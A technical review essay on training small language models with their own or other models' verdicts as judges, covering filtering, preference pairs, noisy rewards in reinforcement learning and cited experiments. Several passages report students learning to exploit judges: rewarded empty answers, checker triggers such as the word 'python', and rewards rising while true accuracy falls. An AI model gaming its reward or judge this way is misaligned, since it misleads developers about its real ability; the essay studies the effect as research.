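A reversed pair can form only when the judge rejects a correct answer, so such rejections matter more here than in a plain filter. Suppose the weak judge's $T$ rose from 90% to 99% while its $F$ stayed at 80%. Of the answers it kept, 65% would still be wrong, and fine-tuning on them would work hardly better than before. But the ratio of correctly ordered to reversed pairs would rise from 2.25 to about 25. A judge that accepts nearly everything and rejects only obvious failures can therefore be a poor filter but still a tolerable source of pairs.

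The weak judge would yield few pairs, however. With four independent answers per prompt, it accepts all four on 47% of prompts, which produces no pair. The stronger judge leaves about 24% of prompts without a pair, nearly always because it rejects all four answers.

### The verdict as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the student writes answers, receives a reward for each, adjusts its parameters and repeats the process. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when the judge that supplies the reward makes mistakes. They studied group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method that compares several answers to the same prompt.

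Their derivation for a single prompt runs as follows.

1. The student writes a group of answers, and the judge gives each a reward $r$ of 1 or 0. The method subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$. The result is the answer's "advantage". Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others.
2. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 with probability $T$ and a wrong one with probability $F$. Subtracting the mean affects both alike. On average, then, the advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by $(T-F)/\sigma$, or $J/\sigma$.
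3. Let $p$ be the probability that the student answers wrongly, and write it as $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. An average training step changes $z$ in proportion to $-p(1-p)J/\sigma$.
4. A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so this factor appears twice.

With learning rate $\eta$, the probability of a wrong answer therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

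where $\sigma(p) = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$ and $q = T - Jp$ is the share of answers that the judge accepts. Everything on the right except $J$ and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If it is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. The exception is a student that never answers correctly ($p = 1$), because it gives the method no correct answer to reinforce.

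The size of $J$ affects the speed. Rad and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that a judge with a $J$ of 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one, though $\sigma$ also differs between judges. At the start of the running example, when 70% of answers are wrong, the equation gives the stronger judge 69% of an oracle's speed and the weak judge 12%. The weak judge would therefore need roughly eight times as much computation as an oracle at the start, and a developer with a fixed budget may not see much of the promised improvement.

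The paper extends the equation to prompts with several kinds of correct and wrong answers. Whether wrong answers become more or less common still depends on $J$ alone, but the correct kind that is most common at the start crowds out the other correct kinds. On the pens problem, solution A's direct multiplication would displace B's route through 80 + 16 if the student already used direct multiplication more often. Many pipelines also penalise the student for drifting away from the starting model. With that penalty, wrong answers settle at an intermediate level instead of vanishing or taking over, and this level is lower than at the start if $J$ is positive and higher if it is negative. When the penalty is strong, the change in their share is proportional to $J$, so a judge as weak as the one in the running example would barely change the student.

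To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs for 10,239 problems. They checked each program with unit tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random to imitate a judge with chosen values of $T$ and $F$. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, with no penalty for drifting. The model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems before training. After it, the results were:

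| $T$ | $F$ | $J$ | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.1 | 0.16% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 20.8% |

The sign of $J$ marks the boundary between gain and loss, but the title's suggestion that noise changes the rate of learning and not its final outcome has less support. The noisier runs had solved fewer problems when training stopped, and they might or might not have caught up later. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ is also much faster than the equation predicts. The paper suggests that failing models write longer answers, which hit the length limit and receive no reward even when they were on the way to a correct solution. This would lower the effective $J$ further.

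Of the two judges with a $J$ of 0.3, the one that never accepts a wrong program did better than the one that never rejects a correct one. Rad and colleagues see this as support for their calculation of how fast errors disappear late in training, but by that calculation the judge that never rejects a correct program should have the advantage. The equation's prediction for early training is a likelier explanation. When only 12.8% of programs are correct, the strict judge accepts about 4% of all programs and the lenient one 74%. The strict judge's smaller $\sigma$ makes its predicted starting speed about 2.3 times as high. A small student that is wrong most of the time should therefore learn better from a judge that errs towards rejection, provided the judge still accepts some programs.

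### Why a majority matters in one case and not in the other

The two theories make opposite predictions for the weak judge. In one, the classifier ends with 0% accuracy because most of the kept labels are wrong, while in the other, the student trained with reinforcement learning ends with 100% because the judge is slightly better than chance.

The classifier learns what is true only from one fixed set of labels. The filter discards rejected examples, and if 67.5% of the remaining labels are wrong, the rule that best fits the data is wrong. In reinforcement learning, rewards shift the student from its current behaviour, and a rejection counts against an answer just as an acceptance counts for it. The student then answers again, so a small advantage can accumulate.

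Each round of filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $T/F$, which is 1.125 for the weak judge. If the student reproduced the kept set perfectly each time and the judge's rates never changed, correct answers would make up less than a third of the data after one round and a majority after eight. The second condition is hard to meet in self-judging, because every update to the student also changes the judge.

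A developer planning a single round of fine-tuning should therefore compare the precision of the kept set with what the student can already do. For reinforcement learning or preference pairs, $J$ within prompts matters more.

### How much noise students have tolerated

Several experiments have found that reinforcement learning still works well when the reward is faulty. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward was the share that a program passed. In the main experiment, each prompt had a fixed probability of being selected, and they reversed every test result for a selected prompt's whole group of answers.

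Without noise, the model's average score on 90 validation problems late in training was 0.890, up from 0.487 before training. With up to 20% noise, the average stayed within one point of that. It was 1.4 points lower at 25% noise and 2.0 points lower at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences (at 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8), so the experiment doesn't establish a safe level of noise. At 40% noise, the model clearly did worse, and its best rate of fully correct programs was 75.6%, compared with 81.4% without noise.

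These rates translate into $J$. A judge that reverses a share $n$ of its verdicts has $T = 1-n$ and $F = n$, so $J = 1-2n$. Noise of 20% gives a $J$ of 0.6, and noise of 40% gives 0.2. The stronger judge's $J$ of 0.70 is in the range where Plesner and colleagues saw little loss. The weak judge's 0.10 is equivalent to 45% noise, past the point where the damage became obvious.

The pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. Reversing a whole group's results reverses every comparison in the group, so the correct comparisons from other groups outweigh the reversed ones over time. Reversing the results of single answers or single tests scrambles the comparisons inside a group. At 10% noise, this scrambling lowered the best scores of Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B by roughly 3 to 5 points, while reversing whole groups lowered them by a point or less. Most of these score differences are based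 on one or two runs.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that read the program and the tests and predicted the results. With Qwen3 30B-A3B as the judge, the 8B student reached a best score of 0.871. With Qwen3 4B, the student peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision, like the weak judge in the running example. Each judge was tested in one run and saw its own student's answers, so the comparison can't isolate which property of the smaller judge caused the worse results.

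Tolerance for wrong rewards varies widely between models and training recipes. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on a standard test, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though a $J$ of 0.4 should only have slowed it down. Their survey also covers experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, in which random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Those experiments left out clipping, the usual limit on how far a single update can move the model, and restoring it recovered about 6 points.

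Damage can also appear on tasks the model wasn't trained on. According to the survey, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics with a noisy reward. The model's score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

### Errors that depend on the answer

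The theory of Rad and colleagues and the controlled noise in these experiments both assume that the chance of a judging error depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on the prompt, the wording or the particular mistake. Cai and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. In the experiments with random reversals, the noise is also drawn anew for each judgment, so a wrong program that earns a reward once will probably not earn one the next time.

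This assumption lets Cai and colleagues replace the judge's verdict $r$ with $(r - F)/(T - F)$, whose average is exactly 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. For the weak judge, an acceptance would count as +2 and a rejection as −8, so individual rewards vary so widely that training can become unstable. They therefore also propose a reweighting that avoids dividing by $J$, and they report that both corrections beat uncorrected training on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Neither can help when $J$ is zero. When $J$ is negative, the first correction still gives the right averages if the developer knows $T$ and $F$, but the reweighting pushes the student in the wrong direction.

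A student that judges by repeating its own working is likely to accept the same wrong answer every time, so its errors aren't random. The consequences can be severe even if $T$ and $F$ look unchanged. Suppose the weak judge is perfect on 20% of prompts, accepts everything on 70% and gets every verdict backwards on the remaining 10%. If 30% of the answers to each prompt are correct, the judge still accepts 90% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones overall. But the equation now applies to each prompt separately. With enough training, accuracy goes to 100% on the first group, stays at 30% on the second and falls to zero on the third, for an average of 41%. If the same error rates were spread evenly over all prompts, accuracy would go to 100%.

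Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested naturally occurring persistent errors. The original MBPP tests accept some wrong programs, the same ones every time. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 problems, rewarding it with either those tests (about three per problem) or a larger set (about 105). Each version had five runs of 400 steps. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new problems the two versions ended only 0.20 points apart. The analysis, planned in advance, put the likely upper limit of that gap at 0.75 points.

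That is surprisingly little harm, given that about half of the 2,821 wrongly rewarded programs in this experiment contained real mistakes. (In the others, the larger test set was at fault or the case was unclear.) The untrained model already produced wrong programs like these, and training kept rewarding them without increasing their share. Two other models of about 1 billion parameters gave similar results. But the run lasted only 400 steps, and a handful of real unit tests is a far better filter than a judge that accepts 80% of wrong answers.

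A checker's errors can severely damage a student that learns to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi survey an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic problems, in which the checker wrongly rewarded any answer with a certain feature. When the feature was the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When it was the opening "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because the student gained too little by using it. Language models used as judges can also have triggers that nobody planted. In another experiment in the survey, the student collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because it had learned that the judge would accept an empty answer.

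An audit before training may miss such a weakness. If the untrained student writes an empty answer once in a thousand attempts, a sample of 400 will probably contain none. During training, the developer can watch for a reward that rises while accuracy on independently graded problems stays the same or falls, as happened with the 4B judge.

### The price of discarding correct answers

A strict judge removes errors but also discards some correct answers. In the running example, the stronger judge discards 60 of the 300 correct answers, twice as many as the weak one. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) provides some evidence of the effect of such losses, although it was designed to study something else.

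They trained Qwen2.5 students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on worked solutions from larger models, using 15 reasoning tasks. Every solution had the correct final answer. Earlier studies had compared teachers in pairs and kept only the problems that both teachers in a pair had solved. Kajitsuka and colleagues trained students with and without this restriction, which removes nothing but correct examples. Average accuracy fell for all four teachers:

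| Teacher | Examples lost | Change in students' accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | −1.78 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.7% | −3.16 |
| QwQ-32B | 7.0% | −2.97 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.7% | −3.61 |

The loss grows with the number of discarded examples, although not proportionally. The effects are large for such small cuts, and the small datasets probably explain much of this. No task had more than 150 examples, and someone with 100,000 would probably not lose three points by discarding 7% of them at random. The cuts were also uneven. On a task about closing brackets, the 72B teacher's set shrank from 90 examples to 44. Most of the results come from single runs.

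But this experiment discarded the problems that one of the two teachers had failed to solve, so the losses weren't random. Judges can produce a similar bias. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A filter like that removes many of the examples from which the student has the most to learn.

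If the stronger judge's rejections were random, generating more candidates would replace the lost answers. The judge would need about 2,700 candidates to keep as many answers as the weak judge keeps from 1,000, and 77% of those kept answers would be correct. But if the stronger judge rejects nearly every correct answer to hard problems, generating more candidates mainly adds solutions to easy ones.

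Training a student only on correct solutions can still make it worse. When Kajitsuka and colleagues trained the same family of students on correct solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, most scored lower on five mathematics tests than they had before training. The cause is uncertain, though students that received fewer updates lost less accuracy. To measure what a filter contributed, a developer should therefore compare the trained student with both the untrained student and one trained on an equally large random sample from the same pool.

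## How well small models have judged their own answers

Most of the small models that researchers have tested resemble the weak judge in the running example more than the stronger one, although much depends on the task and on how the model gives its verdict. The widest range of measurements is in the December 2024 paper by Song and colleagues. On GSM8K, they tested 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, all of them base models, which have had no training in following instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers to each of 1,320 problems and then judged every answer. The generation-verification gap is the change in accuracy when only the accepted answers remain. These are some of the gaps, in percentage points:

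| Model | Accuracy before filtering | Top fifth per problem, multiple choice | Fixed cut-off of 0.8, multiple choice | Written yes/no verdict | Written mark of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | −1.4 | −3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | +3.4 | −6.6 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% | +5.3 | +1.3 | +1.3 | +2.8 |
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 50.2% | +4.6 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +2.1 |
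| Llama-2 7B | 11.6% | +2.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | +4.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 | +2.0 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | −5.6 | −1.1 | +1.8 | +1.7 |

Song and colleagues' claim that the weakest models can't gain from judging their own answers holds only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. Their appendix lists results for eight combinations of format and threshold for each model. Qwen-2 0.5B gains in seven of the eight, and Llama-2 7B never loses. Both models' gains are small enough to dismiss when the verdicts are written, but Qwen-2 0.5B gains 3.4 to 4.6 points when it ranks each problem's answers by multiple-choice score, which is hard to dismiss.

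A model with half a billion parameters can therefore have a little information about which of its answers are correct. If every problem were equally hard, a rise in the share of correct answers from 26.2% to 29.6% after discarding four fifths of the answers would mean that the judge kept about 23% of correct answers and 19% of wrong ones, for a $J$ of about 0.035, a third of the weak judge's. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the true $J$ within a prompt is probably somewhat higher.

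### What the format changes

The gaps are hard to compare across formats because the formats differ in how many answers they discard as well as in how well they separate right from wrong. Ranking keeps only a fifth of the answers. Written marks cluster at 10, so a cut-off of 8 probably discards far fewer answers than ranking does, which limits its effect.

This doesn't explain the poor results of the tournament format, in which the model compares answers in pairs and the winners advance. Five rounds leave one answer in 32, yet accuracy rose by just 0.3 points for Qwen-2 0.5B, so its choices between two answers must have been close to random.

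Song and colleagues conclude that written verdicts are more stable than multiple choice, and their results support this for medium-sized models. Qwen-1.5 14B lost 5.6 points by ranking its answers and gained 1.8 with a written verdict. For Qwen-2 at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the single-token score did better. Combining formats helped only the 1.5B model, whose gap rose to 7.7 points when it kept answers that passed both the ranking and the written mark. The same combination gave the 0.5B model a gap of 3.0 points, slightly less than ranking alone.

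### The trend with compute

The relative gap, the share of the missing accuracy that the filter supplies, grew with model size. When the filter kept answers with a written mark of 8 or more, the gap was 1.6% for Qwen-2 0.5B, 10.0% at 1.5B, 13.7% at 7B and 14.3% at 72B. Song and colleagues describe a steady rise with pre-training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the base model, and conjecture that the relative gap is linear in the logarithm of compute.

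The figures don't always rise with model size. Within Qwen-1.5, the 4B model reached 6.9% and the 7B model only 5.5%. The trend also disappeared in the chat versions of Qwen-1.5 and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5. It did hold for the chat versions of Llama-2, but there were only three. A developer whose student is an instruction-tuned model can't count on the trend.

Filtering also helped less when a stronger model had written the answers. Song and colleagues attribute this to subtler errors, but part of the reason must be that there is less room to improve. Qwen-2 72B is already right 81.7% of the time, so filtering can add at most 18.3 points. Still, they warn that filtering isn't guaranteed to help when a small model judges a larger one.

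In a further experiment, Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters trained over several rounds on the answers that each had accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for all four sizes. The answers also became less diverse. With each round, the 7B model became more likely to solve a problem at least once in a few attempts, but less likely to do so in many attempts.

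This loss occurred when Qwen-1.5 72B judged the 7B model's answers, but not when the answers were checked against an answer key. The likely cause is therefore wrong answers that an imperfect judge keeps accepting.

After the first round, the 7B and 14B models scored higher than the filtered data they had trained on. Song and colleagues traced the extra gain to formatting, as the models had learned to put the answer where the grader checked for it. Researchers who report only a student's accuracy before and after training can wrongly attribute such a gain to the judge.

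### Facts and Sudoku

A model can check an answer to the pens problem by working backwards, but it can't check a trivia answer that way. On 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, Qwen-2 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters answered between 6.5% and 41.5% correctly, and none gained even one point by filtering its own answers. Llama-2 13B lost 2.3 points with a fixed cut-off. Song and colleagues think that a model either learned the fact or didn't, and that asking it again doesn't help. They tested only multiple-choice checks here, so a written check might do better.

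Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that models can often recognise a fact before they can state it. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on sentences containing them. At intervals, they tested whether each model could supply the right answer, accept it when shown it, and reject a wrong one. Recognition came first in every model. Partway through training, a model could judge answers with accuracy well above chance while almost never producing the facts itself.

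The two results are compatible. Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, so there was always a right one to recognise. A student that can't produce a fact will never include the right answer among its own candidates, and the wrong answers it includes are ones it already rates as plausible. Its ability to recognise facts might be more useful for judging a teacher's answers, though the experiment didn't test this.

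When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. A student model that did the same would let outdated answers through when filtering its own training data.

On 288 Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's score from 8.8% to 25.8% but didn't help the Qwen-2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, even though checking a finished 4×4 grid only means looking for the numbers 1 to 4 in every row, column and block. Some large models didn't benefit either. Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B each lost nearly a point, while Llama-3.1 70B gained 5.5 points. Song and colleagues suspect that pre-training data contains plenty of checked mathematics and very little checked Sudoku. They admit this is a guess made after the fact, but it would explain why small models could benefit from judging word problems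 and not from a check that looks simpler.

### Training on the verdicts

A gap in the filtered data is only useful if the student learns from it. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) followed the whole process, from verdict to trained model, on Knights and Knaves puzzles, where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that both of them are knights. If Bob were telling the truth, Ann would be a knight and her statement would be true, which would make Bob a knave. So Bob must be a knave, which makes Ann's statement true and Ann a knight. Checking a proposed solution only requires confirming that each knight's statement is true and each knave's is false.

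Each instruction-tuned model wrote eight answers per puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. With the usual threshold of 0.6, an answer counted as good if at least 10 of the 16 verdicts approved it and as bad if at least 10 rejected it. The rest were discarded. Good and bad answers to the same puzzle then formed preference pairs. This voting removes errors that vary from one verdict to the next, but not errors that the model makes every time.

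The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight. The table gives the share of test puzzles solved. In the revision column, the model also criticised and rewrote its answers, and each pair contained a rejected version and the accepted version that followed it.

| Model | Before training | Own verdicts, threshold 0.6 | Own verdicts with revision | Oracle labels |
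|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 5.6% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

Qi and colleagues report that the 1B model improved from 7.8% to 8.4% with the strictest of four thresholds, 0.8. With the other three, it got worse. A developer without labels for the test puzzles could not have known which threshold to pick, so it is fairer to say that the model did not improve and quite possibly got worse.

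The 4B model did much better and obtained 62% of the improvement that oracle labels gave it. The 12B model obtained 87% with revision. But Qwen2.5-7B obtained only 16%, even though it has more parameters than the 4B model.

Qi and colleagues explain the failure of the 1B model by its low recall, which is another name for the true positive rate. They collected 50 correct and 50 wrong answers from each of two models and looked at the verdicts:

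| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 32% | 30% | 0.02 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52% | 42% | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 1B after training | 36% | 22% | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B after training | 62% | 18% | 0.44 |

The 1B model accepted only 32% of correct answers, which leaves few good examples, and its verdicts hardly depended on whether an answer was correct. By the formula for preference pairs, it would produce 1.1 correctly ordered pairs for each reversed one, compared with 1.5 for the 4B model. Low recall alone would not reverse any pairs. If the 1B model had accepted the same share of correct answers but no wrong ones, every pair containing one correct and one wrong answer would have been ordered correctly.

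With 50 answers of each kind, the 95% interval for $J$ runs from −0.16 to 0.20 for the untrained 1B model and from −0.09 to 0.29 for the 4B model, so this sample can't show that the 4B model was the better judge.

A gain of 9.7 points is surprisingly large if the 4B model's $J$ really was about 0.10, the same as the weak judge's. It is still possible, because preference training can work when only a slight majority of pairs are correctly ordered. Some of the gain may also have come from other traits the accepted answers shared, such as completeness. A control model trained on randomly labelled pairs would have settled this, but the paper doesn't report one.

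Further rounds of self-judging added little. The 4B model reached 43.3% after the second round and 44.1% after the third, using the best threshold each time. With other thresholds, it scored as low as 40.4% after the third round, no better than after the first. Moving to puzzles with four or five people gave 44.8%. Using oracle labels instead of the model's own judgments in the second round gave 53.2%.

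The 4B model solved 78.0% of the puzzles at least once in 32 attempts before training and 78.8% after three rounds. So self-judging mostly made it more reliable on puzzles it could already solve.

### Is there a minimum accuracy?

Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs a base accuracy of roughly 30% on these puzzles before its verdicts contain more signal than noise. The results for their four models fit this threshold. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, started at 17.3% and gained little despite its size.

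The number is less informative than it seems, because it is the 4B model's average over all the test puzzles, while the training pairs came from the easy ones with two or three people. On those easy puzzles, the 4B model was right 62% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B about 40% and the 1B model 21%. Based on these figures, the accuracy that separates a small gain from a large one would be somewhere between 40% and 62%, and four models are too few to narrow that range.

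Song and colleagues' results don't support a general minimum either, since Llama-2 7B solved only 11.6% of the GSM8K problems and still had a positive gap.

Revision seems to need a capable model. When the 4B model revised 100 of its answers once, it fixed 27 of the 41 wrong ones and spoiled 12 of the 59 right ones. Qi and colleagues report that the 1B model fixed and spoiled nearly equal numbers of answers, especially on harder puzzles.

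Outside the puzzles, the gains were small. Qi and colleagues had the 4B model judge its own answers to 20,000 open-ended prompts and trained it on the result. Its score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems with tables. On GSM8K, it fell from 89.2% to 89.0%. Doubling the data to 40,000 examples produced little further improvement and lowered some scores.

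### Weak and strong judges in self-correction

An older experiment kept the student the same and changed the judge. In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2 13B and Gemma 7B to criticise and rewrite faulty solutions. A separate verifier decided which solutions needed rewriting. The small models' own verifiers had been trained on solutions labelled with an answer key, an advantage that an ordinary student lacks.

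Self-verification raised GSM8K accuracy by only 0.3 points for LLaMA and 0.4 for Gemma. With GPT-4 as the verifier, the same rewriting models gained 4.2 and 6.2 points. They could correct a fair number of mistakes once a reliable verifier had identified them.

Without verifier training, the models accepted most of their own wrong solutions. LLaMA-2 13B got 62.8% of the problems wrong but flagged only 3.7% of its solutions. Even if all the flagged solutions were wrong, it accepted 94% of its wrong solutions. The same calculation gives a minimum of 71% for Gemma 7B.

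A more capable judge can also give worse results. In a test with a better-trained LLaMA student, which started at 42.7% accuracy, using GPT-3.5 as the verifier lowered accuracy by 11.2 points, while the student's own verifier raised it by 0.1. This happened even though GPT-3.5 had the higher F1 score for detecting errors. The likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues had tuned the threshold of the student's verifier to maximise final accuracy, so it rejected solutions only when rewriting them tended to help. GPT-3.5 was not tuned this way, and each correct solution it rejected went to a rewriting model that could make it wrong.

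### Reports of success

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) got much better results in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, where they trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. One task was Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 with 7 × 3 − 2. Accuracy improved by about 20%, similar to the gain when a program checked the answers.

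The training worked with only one of four judging prompts, the most explicit. With the others, the student found expressions that the judge wrongly accepted, and its real performance suffered. Simonds and colleagues revised the successful prompt to reduce false acceptances, which requires a way to recognise them. The training used no answer key, but a developer would need labelled examples to revise the prompt in the same way for a new task.

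On simple integrals, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of correct ones. That puts its $J$ near 0.8, above the stronger judge's 0.70, though false acceptances rose gradually during training. The student also reached 43% on the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, which the paper reports as an 8% improvement. This is weaker evidence, because the exam has only 20 problems and the training set consisted of 9,000 variations on them.

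Qi and colleagues point to three methods, R-Zero, EMPO and INTUITOR, that have also improved smaller models, of 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, without labels. These results don't necessarily contradict the failures above, because not all three methods require the model to judge whether an answer is correct. INTUITOR rewards the student for being confident in its answer, and EMPO uses entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities or answers are. A student might improve by becoming more consistent and still be unable to tell whether a given solution is correct.

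The starting model matters too. INTUITOR trains base models, which have a lot to gain from learning to answer in the expected form. In the scores that Qi and colleagues collected, Qwen2.5-7B reached 87.3% on GSM8K and 75% on MATH500 after INTUITOR training, while the instruction-tuned version, with no self-training, scored 90.2% and 73.5%. Some of the figures come from different papers, so small differences mean little, but INTUITOR seems to have brought the base model to about the same level as instruction tuning would have.

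Contamination could also contribute. GSM8K and MATH have been public for years, and a model whose pre-training data included a problem may recognise the right answer without checking the solution. Qi and colleagues chose logic puzzles partly to avoid this. None of these experiments measures how much contamination contributes, though it's unlikely to explain the Countdown results, since a program can generate new Countdown problems.

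The clearest evidence that the task matters comes from Qwen2.5-7B, which improved when trained on its own verdicts on Countdown but barely improved on Knights and Knaves. Judging a Countdown answer means checking one line of arithmetic, while judging a Knights and Knaves answer requires keeping track of who is lying through a chain of statements. The training methods also differed, so the task may not explain the whole difference. But oracle labels raised the model's Knights and Knaves score by 13 points, so the model had room to improve and its own verdicts weren't good enough to achieve that gain.

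### What parameter count predicts

Within one model family and on one task, larger models are usually better judges. Qi and colleagues compared the verdicts of two Gemma 3 models with labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could see the correct answers. They used 60 questions per task and four different judging prompts:

| Task | Gemma 3 4B, verdicts that were right | Gemma 3 27B, verdicts that were right |
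|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 81–89% | 90–94% |
| Knights and Knaves | 53–60% | 68–90% |

The 27B model was better on both tasks. But the 4B model judged mathematics more accurately than the 27B model judged puzzles with three of the four prompts. These are raw agreement rates, so the mathematics scores may overstate how well both models judge mathematics if most of the answers were correct. Changing the prompt changed the 27B model's puzzle score by 22 points, about as much as the difference in model size did.

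Results are even less predictable across model families. Qwen-2 1.5B made up 10.0% of its missing accuracy on GSM8K with written marks, while Llama-2 7B, with more than four times as many parameters, made up 0.4%. A judge also doesn't have to be better at solving the problems than the model it judges. In another experiment by Simonds and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 42% on the integration exam, and a 7B student rose from 50% to 67% with GPT-4o as its judge.

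The evidence doesn't support a fixed size below which self-judging fails. A 0.5B model gained a little on word problems, 7B models gained nothing on Sudoku, and a 4B model gained more than a 7B model on the same logic puzzles. A developer can reasonably expect a student of about 1 billion parameters to judge at close to chance until an audit shows otherwise. Between 4 and 12 billion, published results range from nearly useless to nearly as good as an answer key, so a developer learns more by checking the model's verdicts on a few hundred labelled answers to the actual task than from the parameter count.

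## Why a student approves its own mistakes, and what repeated rounds do

Comparing a student's verdicts with a few hundred labelled answers shows how reliable they are on average, but the average can hide prompts on which the student consistently prefers its own mistake. This happens because the student checks its answer with the same knowledge and tendencies that led to the mistake.

Solution C to the pens problem, which contains 96 − 29 = 77, shows what such a habit might look like. Subtracting 9 from 6 requires borrowing a ten from the 90, but in C the 90 is never reduced. A student that makes this mistake once in twenty attempts will probably get 67 when it checks C, and will reject it. If it makes the mistake every time, it will get 77 again and accept C, and it will also accept 45 as the answer to 52 − 17. Wrong knowledge has the same effect, since a student that has learned the wrong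 boiling point for a liquid will use it in both its solution and its check.

### A judge that solves the problem again

Suppose the student judges each candidate by solving the problem once more and accepting the candidate if the answers match. The chance that it accepts an answer is then the chance that it would give that answer itself. If it answers correctly with probability $p$ and gives each wrong answer $j$ with probability $w_j$, then

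$$T = p, \qquad F = \frac{\sum_j w_j^2}{1-p}$$

The squares appear because a wrong answer gets through only if the student makes the same mistake twice, once when writing the answer and once when judging it. This happens often with a habitual mistake but rarely with scattered ones.

Suppose that on 70% of prompts, the student is right 60% of the time and its errors are spread across many different answers. On the other 30%, it gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer 20% of the time, and various other wrong answers the remaining 20%.

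| | 70% of prompts | 30% of prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 60% | 20% | 48% |
| $T$ | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| $F$ | about 0 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| $J$ | 0.60 | −0.25 | 0.34 |
| Kept answers that are correct | about 100% | 10% | 71% |

The problem isn't visible in the last column, where filtering raises the share of correct answers from 48% to 71% and the $J$ of 0.34 is well above the weak judge's 0.10. Taking equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each prompt doesn't reveal it either, because the average $J$ within prompts is also about 0.34. A developer has to calculate $J$ separately for the prompts on which the student's most common answer is wrong.

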